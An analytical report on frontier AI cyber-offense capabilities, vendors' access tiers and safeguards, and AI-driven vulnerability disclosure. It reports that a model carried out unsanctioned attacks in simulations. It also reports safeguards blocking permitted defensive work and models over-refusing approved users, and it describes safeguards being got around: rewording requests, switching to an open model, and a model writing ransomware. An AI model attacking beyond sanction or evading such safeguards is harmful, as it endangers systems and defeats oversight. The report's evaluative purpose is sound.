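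Specialized training has had mixed results. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym but worse on ExploitBench with the standard 300 turns. The gap narrowed at 600 turns, so the specialized model may have done worse partly because it reasons at greater length and runs out of turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber was also better at judging the severity of new zero-days, but worse on a test that combined discovery with report writing, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. Sol already had most of the skill, so the retraining changed refusals much more than ability.

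Astra was a bigger step. OpenAI's September results, measured with production safeguards off, include two of its own tests. One is a new version of ExploitBench with 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. The other, Sandbox Bench, has 22 targets modeled on software OpenAI uses internally, such as programs that read files or filter network traffic.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
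| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench, original flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra may have learned about the older flaws in training, which makes its perfect score the least informative result in the table. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one, and used that to get code execution. OpenAI built the new version of the test to avoid this problem, and Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%. Memory does not account for the whole drop, because some of the new flaws may not be exploitable and the two versions score partial progress differently.

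Sol's 5.5% also understates its ability, because Sol often ran out of turns. With fewer limits it scored 11.5%, which makes Astra's success rate about three and a half times Sol's instead of seven times.

Scores from different sources are even harder to compare. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of ExploitGym in the researchers' own test, but Machine Heart puts its June score at almost 26%. OpenAI's tests of Astra and Sol had no time limit and used a later, 869-task version of the benchmark. A developer that adopted a rule such as "restrict any model above 30%" would have to specify the test conditions in detail.

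In the expert-led assessments that contributed to Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI specialists supervised the model as it attacked a browser and an operating-system kernel. The specialists could intervene for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra could direct up to 64 subordinate agents. It took 29 hours to break out of the browser's sandbox and run code on the computer. The specialists then found that the browser build lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra gained full control of the kernel within 12 hours.

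Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more cautious. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave Astra and Sol goals to achieve on current software and devices, without planting any flaws. Astra achieved 86 of 226 goals and Sol achieved 34. Astra also found zero-days in a widely used database and a mobile device. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

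The two accounts are difficult to reconcile, because OpenAI says the browser and kernel it tested were hardened. The companies may define "hardened" differently, or OpenAI may have given the model more time and more agents. Outsiders can't yet check, because OpenAI is withholding the products' names while their makers fix the flaws. Astra can at least build complete chains against some widely used software without an expert's guidance, but not reliably.

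### Where new models add most

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploit development and a less certain one in discovery. It combined the benchmark scores into an index and found the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Because the index consists mostly of exploit tests, it can't show how discovery changed.

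For discovery, Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organizations published. The monthly total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The curl project is a useful comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found little there, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that the problems it found were more advanced than those the earlier tools had found.

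OpenAI ran both kinds of test on Sol and Astra, so its figures also allow a comparison of the two skills. Astra scored 6 percentage points higher than Sol on SEC-bench Pro, 12 higher on ExploitGym and at least 27 higher on the recent V8 flaws, which suggests that exploit writing improved more.

However, Sol's score on SEC-bench Pro left little room for improvement. Astra cut the failure rate there by about 30%, compared with 17% on ExploitGym and 31% on the recent V8 flaws. If only 65% of ExploitGym's flaws are exploitable, as Epoch AI assumes, Astra cut failures on the exploitable ones by about 35%. Measured by the reduction in failure rate, discovery improved nearly as much as exploit writing.

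There is good evidence that Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits, but the evidence for Astra is weak. The most visible change in 2026 was in turning a crash into control of the program, which most models could rarely do in the spring. Having to use an older model probably hurts a vetted defender's ability to judge which ordinary flaws an attacker could use more than the ability to find them.

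### Malware development

None of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection scores models on writing ransomware, implants or other malware. The cybersecurity tests in OpenAI's system card for Astra don't include a separate score for writing malware either. One likely reason is that success is hard to define. An exploit either runs the attacker's code or doesn't, while an implant's quality depends on which security products it has to evade, and these change constantly.

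Irregular's Evasion challenges come closest to testing this task. Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts and Sol in 51%, although Astra improved on Sol in the set's other two parts, network attacks and exploitation. Models may improve more slowly at avoiding detection, but the whole set has only 22 challenges, so it could easily miss a moderate improvement. A model that wrote a working implant would also score poorly on a test of evasion alone if every antivirus program detected the implant.

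Capability tests provide better evidence about malware analysis than about malware writing, and far more defenders need analysis. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, using 262 program files built from privately developed software, some of it for removing malware. Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and Sol 55.9%. The same skill can also help attackers look for flaws in commercial software. But a developer can at least measure how much allowing malware analysis helps defenders, whereas these tests provide almost no measure of how much allowing malware writing would help attackers.

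### Autonomous operations

In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. Each task tests a particular skill in isolation, while a real intrusion requires dozens of connected steps. AISI therefore built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which an agent has to find and carry out a whole attack by itself.

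The best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines in four sections of a network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

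Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second, finishing it in 2 of 10 attempts, and that no model had completed "Cooling Tower". In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

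Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. If both had the same underlying success rate, a gap at least as large as 6 to 3 would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. It matters more that two companies' models could complete the whole range at all, since an attacker can run an agent repeatedly and may need only one success.

The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to get past the perimeter or deceive an employee. Nobody is watching for intruders, there is no security software to avoid, and an agent that would have triggered dozens of alerts gets the same score as one that would have gone unnoticed. Together with Irregular's flat results on evasion, these limits leave considerable doubt about whether agents could successfully attack organizations with a working security team. They are less reassuring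 for the many small organizations that don't have one.

Later tests suggest that models have continued to improve. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol. But a model that can complete a long attack may still be unable to keep it within bounds. In September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

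### What attackers could get elsewhere

A new model's marginal uplift depends largely on how far open-weight models trail it. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

The lag gives a rough idea of how long a restriction can keep a capability scarce. Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview in April 2026, so at that lag an open-weight model would match it between August and November. This assumes that open models can repeat Mythos Preview's jump in exploit writing. If they followed the earlier trend instead, they would match it about 7 months later, in the first half of 2027.

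ExploitGym suggests that open-weight models' lag behind closed ones can matter a great deal for exploits. GLM-5.1, the only open-weight model in the main results, solved 4 tasks, while Mythos Preview solved 157. But Anthropic's Opus 4.7 solved only 7, so GLM-5.1 was close to some leading closed models and far behind only the newest. GLM-5.1 also refused 23 tasks, which an attacker could retrain it to attempt. When one or two developers are far ahead, their access rules can withhold a capability that attackers can't get elsewhere, but only until open models catch up.

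Attackers already have more AI help available for discovering flaws. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, and AISLE has a commercial interest in the comparison. Still, both attackers and defenders can run a cheap model over the same code many times.

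### Attackers of differing skill

ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's ranges test agents working alone, so their scores are only an indirect guide to uplift, and those scores mean different things for experts and beginners. Measuring uplift directly would require comparing people who have the model with equally skilled people who don't.

An expert can benefit from work that a benchmark counts as a failure. The ExploitGym paper notes that sophisticated attackers could turn an agent's partial results into working exploits. A model that stops halfway up ExploitBench's ladder might save an exploit writer several days. In OpenAI's August announcement, an executive at the security firm SpecterOps said GPT-5.6-Cyber had needed less than a day for problems that earlier models had failed to solve over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. This is a customer's testimonial, and it compares one model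 with another, but an expert attacker could expect the same kind of gain.

A beginner can't finish a partial exploit, so the rate of complete successes matters most for beginners. Cheng and colleagues expect exploit development to require much less expertise as models like Mythos Preview become common, and the results with defenses turned on make that plausible.

But the benchmarks come with much of the preparation that a beginner would have to do alone. In ExploitGym, the agent starts with a flaw that someone else has chosen and confirmed, the exact program it must attack, and a target it can reset after every failed attempt. Against a real target, the first failed attempt may crash the program and alert its owner.

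## What the restrictions block, and what they cost defenders

OpenAI measured Astra's abilities with its production safeguards off, but customers use the model with them on, so what a vetted user can do depends on how much the safeguards let through. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested how much offensive work gets through in their access tiers, but those tests didn't measure how much honest work the safeguards block. Most of the evidence that safeguards hinder defenders therefore comes from general usage figures and reports from individual users.

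### Anthropic's test of its access tiers

When Anthropic introduced its tiers in October 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. The model attempted each of the benchmark's 10 challenges five times at each level of access. Help Net Security reports the results for three levels, and ETV Bharat gives the model's success rate with no safeguards.

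| Access | Trials blocked | Trials that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No verified access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point in the trial | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| No safeguards | Not applicable | 67.6% |

The success rate under Red Team Access is almost the same as the rate without safeguards. But with only 50 trials, the true rate under Red Team Access could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 79%, and the range is probably wider because the trials repeat the same 10 challenges. The safeguards blocked none of the attacks, which is stronger evidence that they didn't lower the success rate. The 16 failures probably came from the limits of the model's skill.

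The classifiers blocked every trial without verified access at the first prompt, probably because the benchmark's instructions looked like an attack from the start. This shows that the classifiers recognize an open request for an intrusion. A real attacker could disguise the purpose or spread the work over several harmless-looking requests, and the test doesn't measure how well the classifiers block someone trying to evade them.

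Under Defense Access, the blocks could come later, so the model may have finished some stages before the safeguards stopped it, and an expert could continue by hand from there. The four successes also matter, because Defense Access doesn't cover offensive operations. At a success rate of 8%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be independent, since all four successes may have come from one or two easy challenges. But if an attacker can keep trying, Anthropic has to notice the failed attempts. It can look for them in the data it retains, and it can narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time.

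### What Red Team Access still withholds

On this test, Red Team Access withholds almost none of the model's ability. The remaining restrictions depend on the target and the effect of the attack. Help Net Security reports that the tier still has real-time blocks on actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, including tests of high-risk safety systems, which Anthropic reserves for Specialized Access.

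An agent needs much the same skills to move through a power company's network as through a retailer's. To block one and allow the other, a classifier has to identify the kind of organization from file names, addresses and program output. That may be easy when the agent is sending commands to a turbine, but much harder a few steps earlier, when it has only found an ordinary office computer.

None of the 50 Red Team trials triggered these blocks, so the benchmark can't show whether they work. Anthropic could find out by running the same attack against a simulated retailer and a simulated power grid, then comparing how often the safeguards blocked it.

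According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic says the results give it confidence that it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. The Defense Access result partly supports this, because the safeguards stopped most of the attacks. But safety at the Red Team tier depends on choosing trustworthy organizations and monitoring them, and the benchmark tested neither, so the Red Team result doesn't support the claim.

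### OpenAI's completion test

OpenAI also ran the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, the refusal test it ran on its access levels, on its previous specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. That model responded to 57.3% of the advanced requests, compared with 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2.0% of the requests with the screening lifted and 1.5% with it on, so the screening stopped about a quarter of the requests that the model would otherwise have answered.

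The screening may still be very good, because the refusals left almost nothing for it to block. To measure it, OpenAI would have to test GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses very little, with the screening that ordinary users face. That would also show how well the screening would protect the public if someone stopped the general model from refusing.

Because the test counts responses and not working attacks, OpenAI's 95% can't be compared with Anthropic's 68% on CyScenarioBench, which measures success.

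The two tests do suggest that the companies rely on different safeguards. Opus 5.5 went from no successes to a 68% success rate without the blocks, so Anthropic's classifiers provided nearly all the protection on this benchmark. Anthropic also lists safety training among its safeguards, but that training did little here. If that holds more widely, an attacker who got past Anthropic's classifiers would meet few refusals from the model, while one who got past OpenAI's screening would still face them.

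However, the difference may come partly from the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused bare requests for attack tools but wrote exploits on benchmarks, and Opus 5.5 might also refuse more often if asked directly for a password-stealing tool.

GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI described as its most permissive option, still declined about 43% of the advanced requests in the test. This is the best measurement of how much refusals hinder approved specialists. OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had complained of persistent refusals and trained the next model to refuse less.

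### How often the safeguards stop honest work

The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that in at least 95% of early sessions with Claude Fable 5, the safeguards passed no requests to the older Opus 4.8. This figure doesn't measure the rate of false positives (blocks on harmless requests) in security work, because it covers all users, and most never ask about security. If security work made up 3% of sessions, the safeguards could interrupt every one of those sessions and the figure would still be correct. The remaining sessions, where the safeguards did step in, also include requests that Anthropic was right to block and requests about biology.

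SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer classifier interventions on the later Claude Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Opus 5 may search source code for vulnerabilities, but its classifiers still block penetration testing, exploit generation and the search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. A company that wants to check software it has bought may need to search the compiled program, because vendors often don't supply the source code. The 85% figure is a forecast, and it doesn't measure what share of the remaining interventions are mistakes.

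A false-positive rate has been published for a different Anthropic system, self-assessment, in which Claude judges each conversation after it has answered. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5 the system catches 94% of high-priority harmful conversations, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The system covers all kinds of harm, not just cyberattacks, and Anthropic checked it against a more expensive classifier that can also be wrong.

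Even a 1% false-positive rate would cause trouble if the system blocked people. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations are harmful, the system would catch 94 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be mistakes. Because self-assessment only marks conversations for later review, a mistake takes up a reviewer's time, whereas in a blocking classifier it would interrupt a user's work.

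None of these figures shows how often the restrictions block legitimate security work, the rate that matters most to defenders. A developer could measure it by running several hundred ordinary defensive tasks through each tier and counting how many are blocked. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether a tier that blocks 46 of 50 attacks does so selectively or blocks nearly everything that mentions an exploit.

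### Blocked malware analysis

Blocks can hit work that a developer wants to allow, such as malware analysis. In July 2026, Anthropic classed malware reverse engineering as benign on Fable 5 and said that any blocks on benign work were likely to be false positives. By October, it was warning in the help article for its verification program that malware analysis could be interrupted for people without verified access. In the announcement of the new tiers, Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work".

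The likely cause is that analysts and malware authors both give the model malicious code. Analysts ask what it does, and malware authors ask why it doesn't work. Anthropic wants to allow the first request and prohibits the second, but a question such as "what happens after this function fails?" could belong to either, so a cautious classifier will block some requests of both kinds.

Defense Access includes malware analysis, so professionals can apply to have this restriction loosened. But they must prove their identity to do work that Anthropic thought three months earlier had almost no potential for abuse. This is a small burden for a full-time analyst, but a larger one for a system administrator who finds a suspicious file twice a year and has no reason to join a security program beforehand.

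### What users report

*Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) recounts a November 2026 blog post in which a product engineer complained about being blocked during an even simpler task. He had asked Claude Code to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project. Claude found one that he could fix with a single line, but the safeguards then stopped the work and directed him to the verification program. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model available through a host in the EU.

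This is one person's experience, and the engineer did not say which Claude model he was using, although more than 500 votes on the forum Hacker News suggest that many readers sympathized. The block was probably a mistake under Anthropic's own rules, which let anyone use its public models to look for flaws in source code they own. Cornelißen notes that the company's usage policy expressly permits research on a user's own systems.

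The block moved the analysis to a model that Anthropic can't monitor instead of preventing it. For simple flaws, which open models can find, such a block slows honest users down and gives little protection.

Cornelißen advises developers to explain that the project is theirs and that they want to defend it, because a bare request to find flaws is more likely to fail. The advice is sensible, but an attacker can follow it too. If a short explanation is enough to make a request succeed, the safeguards will tend to stop people who leave it out, whether or not they mean harm.

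In April 2026, Helton, a red teamer, found that the safeguards could both block legitimate work and allow prohibited work. A few days after they blocked his routine Git question, he received approval for dual-use work. The approval letter excluded only a few things, including ransomware, but he reports that Claude Code wrote ransomware when he asked for it. His post doesn't establish whether the code would have worked against a real target, and Anthropic has since replaced that version of the program.

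### Delays and refusals after approval

Approval doesn't end the interruptions, as Anthropic warns its members. Some interruptions have an administrative cause. On most products, an administrator has to assign the new access to particular people or projects before it takes effect, so someone working in the wrong project is still subject to the standard safeguards.

User limits can also interrupt a whole team's work. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts toward the 75 users allowed under Red Team Access. If an organization exceeds that limit, all its projects lose verified access until it removes someone. A company that hurriedly adds people during a large security test could therefore cut off everyone who already had access.

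Anthropic says high demand has pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target, although applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use that tier while they wait. These delays are tolerable for planned work, but an organization that first discovers the restrictions during an intrusion may need help within hours. Hugging Face's responders reportedly could not use frontier models during the July 2026 intrusion into the company's systems. Organizations that expect to rely on these models in an emergency should get approval in advance and keep an open-weight model ready.

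Data retention also creates a risk, because a security review may fully describe flaws that the company has not yet fixed, and a retained copy is another place from which someone could steal that description. Cornelißen recommends that teams involve the people responsible for data protection and security in deciding whether to accept this risk. For some companies, a weaker model on their own servers may be safer.

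### Who is left out

Independent researchers, whom Anthropic excludes from Red Team Access, may not get the working exploit that a bug bounty program asks for. On CyScenarioBench, there were 4 successes with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access. But the benchmark tests whole intrusions, which most independent researchers don't need to run, and it doesn't show how often Defense Access blocks a simple proof of concept.

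Eligibility depends partly on whether a researcher has registered a company. Anthropic states no minimum size for testing firms that have a vulnerability credit, so a researcher who registered a company and reported a flaw through it might qualify, although meeting the listed criteria doesn't guarantee approval. Without a credit or accreditation, a firm needs two certified testers, so a lone consultant would not qualify. The owner of a one-person firm would also have to attest to background checks and company-controlled devices, but these safeguards mean much less when the owner is the only employee.

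Organizations have some advantages as customers, because colleagues may notice misuse and a company usually has more to lose than someone with a new account. But much of what independent researchers need does not involve a client's network. For example, they could test an exploit for public software on their own computer without anyone else's permission. Anthropic could open that work to individuals with a record of responsible reporting and still reserve operations against other people's systems for organizations.

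Cost and account type exclude others. The program isn't available on Anthropic's free plan, so an unpaid open-source maintainer has to buy a subscription before applying. A small consultancy on the Team plan may have skilled testers and proper contracts and still need a different account before Anthropic will consider it for offensive work.

Selective access also affects competition between security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that advantage in the industry used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. A firm without approval has to compete for the same clients with a weaker tool. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies. A firm that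 builds its services on one of these models therefore depends on the developer's continued approval.

### The case for a safety margin

Anthropic does not deny that it blocks honest work, and it defends this as a consequence of keeping a safety margin. If the company set the boundary exactly where it thought harmful requests began, small errors would let some harmful requests through.

The break-even model shows why a careful developer might block requests even if most of them come from honest users. With the invented figures for a task that defenders use often, blocking a request is worthwhile once the chance of abuse exceeds 1 in 41. At that threshold, 40 of every 41 blocked requests come from honest users. A high share of false positives therefore does not by itself show that a safeguard is badly set.

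A block on Fable 5 also harms the user less than a complete refusal would, because the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. For a routine question, an honest user may get an answer that is only slightly worse. But Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, and its answers are likely to fall furthest short of Fable 5's on hard problems, where defenders most need the stronger model.

The argument for a wide margin holds only if the developer has no better way to reduce the risk. Better classifiers can separate the same requests with fewer mistakes. Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer requests than its predecessor. If it is as well protected as Anthropic says, many of the earlier blocks resulted from imprecise classifiers and gave the public no extra protection.

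Vetting also weakens the case for a margin, because it lowers the chance that a request comes from an abuser. If that chance falls from 1 in 30 among the public to 1 in 1,000 among approved users, the developer should block a request from the public but allow the same request from an approved user. It should keep blocking approved users only where the possible harm is much greater or defenders gain very little. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused 43% of advanced requests from users approved for exactly that kind of work, which is hard to justify by that standard.

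## What defenders have achieved

The organizations in Project Glasswing have had Anthropic's Mythos models since April 2026. Help Net Security reports that by July they had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems. Anthropic's scans of open-source software found about 5,500 more between April and October. More than 33,000 of all these vulnerabilities, about a quarter, are rated high or critical in severity.

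These totals come from vulnerability discovery. Exploits helped confirm some findings, but none of the totals includes malware or attacks on live networks.

### What the totals count

Anthropic thinks its figures are probably too low, because they cover only some of the partners. Outsiders can't easily check the figures, because most of the flaws are in the partners' own systems. Partners may also count flaws differently. If the same mistake appears in ten files, one partner might record ten flaws and another only one.

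The total also doesn't show how many of these flaws the partners would have found anyway. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives some comparisons. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and its team considered the false positive rate lower than human testers'. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

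Mozilla's comparison is the most informative because the same organization used two models on much the same program, and it used the older one first, when the easy flaws were still there to find. But Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the newer model may not account for the whole difference.

The number of serious flaws depends on who rates them. curl's *CVE-2026-10536* describes a memory error that affects only programs using an extremely rare option, and the maintainers rate it low. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, rates the same flaw critical, at 9.8 out of 10. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found a similar gap in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among open-source findings rated by both Claude and the projects' maintainers, Claude rated 91.5%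 high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

### Found, confirmed, reported and patched

Anthropic publishes more detail about its open-source scans than about its partners' work. The table gives the totals for a year of findings, which Anthropic (2026) published on its disclosure dashboard on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct flaw that Claude suspected |
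| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that an outside security firm examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Findings that the firm judged real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers answered |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which maintainers released a fix |

The first big drop comes from a shortage of reviewers. Six outside firms reproduce each suspected flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By then Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

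The number of unverified reports later fell to 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many findings it had reported because they duplicated its other findings, along with some that it withdrew. Some maintainers therefore probably had to deal with the same flaw twice.

Anthropic's confirmation rate of 94.2% applies only to findings that the outside firms reviewed. The confirmed findings include flaws that someone had already reported, and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix because they involve attacks the software isn't meant to resist. The rate therefore doesn't measure how many of the bugs matter, though it does show that Claude rarely reports a bug that doesn't exist.

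The last drop, from reported flaws to patched ones, is the largest. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws. Even this figure overstates the protection, because a patch helps only people who install it. When the flaw is in a library, developers of programs that use the library have to adopt the new version before their users can get the fix.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an even lower number of fixes, 217, and calls it a staggering failure. Garrity took the number from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings and does not match the dashboard. He had noticed a similar mismatch in September and wondered whether Anthropic had reviewed the ledger properly. By his count, the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, while the dashboard's total rose by 208,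 from 421 to 629.

Even at the higher figure of 208 patches in about two months, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the roughly 4,450 unpatched flaws that Anthropic had reported. The real backlog is smaller, because maintainers will never fix some of these flaws and fix others without announcing it. But Anthropic's models flagged nearly 12,000 more candidate flaws in the same two months.

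Garrity also traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, including a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost. He concludes that the danger was exaggerated. Attackers may also have exploited so few because maintainers fixed the flaws in time, which is the purpose of disclosure.

### Why some organizations patch faster

By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: most reports were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before its details become public, some patches had no public notice, and maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic expected many more patches as the 90 days ran out. In November, the patched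 share was still about the same, although the November figures also include minor flaws.

Companies fixing their own code did much better than open-source projects. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests patches, fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who owns the code. A company can assign paid staff to its own code, while an open-source fix usually depends on volunteers, who have to agree on the timing of disclosure with whoever found the flaw.

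Those customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model that did poorly on the exploit benchmark ExploitGym. A model can evidently help find and patch flaws without being good at exploiting them. Anthropic hasn't said how serious the 2,100 flaws were, so they may have been easier to find than those in Firefox.

Models can also write the patches. In June, Anthropic said that many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to do this and to check code before release. A flaw that a developer removes before release needs no disclosure or update, so checking code before release may be the most efficient way to use the model's ability to find flaws.

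### Curl's experience

The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer library, have published an unusually detailed account of receiving reports of flaws found by AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, described the first Mythos scan in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and produced five findings, only one of which was a confirmed vulnerability. Garrity counts three of the others as false alarms and one as an ordinary bug.

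Curl later joined OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request. On 5 November, it sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the rest low. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts in daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
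| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, Anthropic's suggested change would have created the very vulnerability that the report warned about.

Of the 45 curl reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The 91% is close to Anthropic's confirmation rate, but a maintainer might find that rate misleading because so few of the reports identified vulnerabilities. Curl is a hard test, though, because it is one of the most thoroughly checked programs of its kind and the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

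Stenberg wrote that the invented flaws common in earlier AI reports had practically disappeared since spring 2026, and that AI tools now often supplied good reproducers, programs that trigger the problem. But he complained about the number and length of the reports. Every recent report to curl had involved AI in some way, and most ran to hundreds of lines. Some of Anthropic's proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 problems were still unresolved when he wrote.

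The project had already changed how it works to cope. Its June release fixed eighteen vulnerabilities, a record for curl according to daniel.haxx.se's *Release presentation*, and the October release fixed twenty-two. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July to rest. Since 26 October, they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them.

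Stenberg acknowledges that public reports also give attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Discovery on this scale can therefore weaken the secrecy that responsible disclosure depends on. A developer that unlocks discovery for thousands of vetted users should expect many of them to send their findings to the same few maintainers.

### Whether an exploit speeds up the fix

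On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported a memory error in curl that a malicious server could use to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The report included a complete test setup that reproduced the problem. Curl's maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours, rated its severity high and released the fix on 14 October, two weeks earlier than planned. It was only the third flaw they had rated that severely since 2021.

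An attack would be very hard in practice because it depends on memory details that vary between systems. Stenberg thinks a failed attempt would most likely crash the program, which is why the maintainers didn't rate the flaw critical. They moved the release after seeing how the error could let an attacker run code, and did not require an exploit that worked reliably on other machines.

Stenberg attributes the early release to the flaw's significance, so it is unclear how much the demonstration contributed, though it probably helped the maintainers confirm the report quickly. The 45 reports in November also came with reproducers, but these did not make minor bugs urgent. Even a reproducer that shows only an unexpected result saves the maintainer some work, and it can also move a fix up the queue if it shows serious consequences.

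Anthropic's other examples support a similar distinction. Mythos Preview built an exploit for wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The exploit forged the certificates that prove a website's identity, so an attacker could have passed off a fake site as a bank's. A crash would not have revealed that danger. But *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement from April, also describes a case in which the crash itself was the harm, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it.

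The launch announcement describes one full exploit chain, in which Mythos Preview combined several Linux kernel flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers have patched the wolfSSL, OpenBSD and Linux flaws, but Anthropic hasn't compared how quickly they fixed flaws with and without a working exploit. That comparison would be the best evidence for giving defenders more than proofs of concept.

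### OpenAI's findings

OpenAI has reported fewer results from real software, but more of them involve exploits. In August, besides the two V8 flaws, OpenAI listed three sets of findings from GPT-5.6-Cyber:

- at least five vulnerabilities in a popular mobile operating system, including a chain that gives an untrusted app greater control of the phone
- three critical vulnerabilities in a popular database, including a way to run code on it remotely
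- over 400 vulnerabilities in a popular operating-system kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges

The mobile chain is the clearest case of a specialized model combining flaws to produce something a software maker could use. The maker learns which flaws let an app gain that control, and fixing even one may break the chain.

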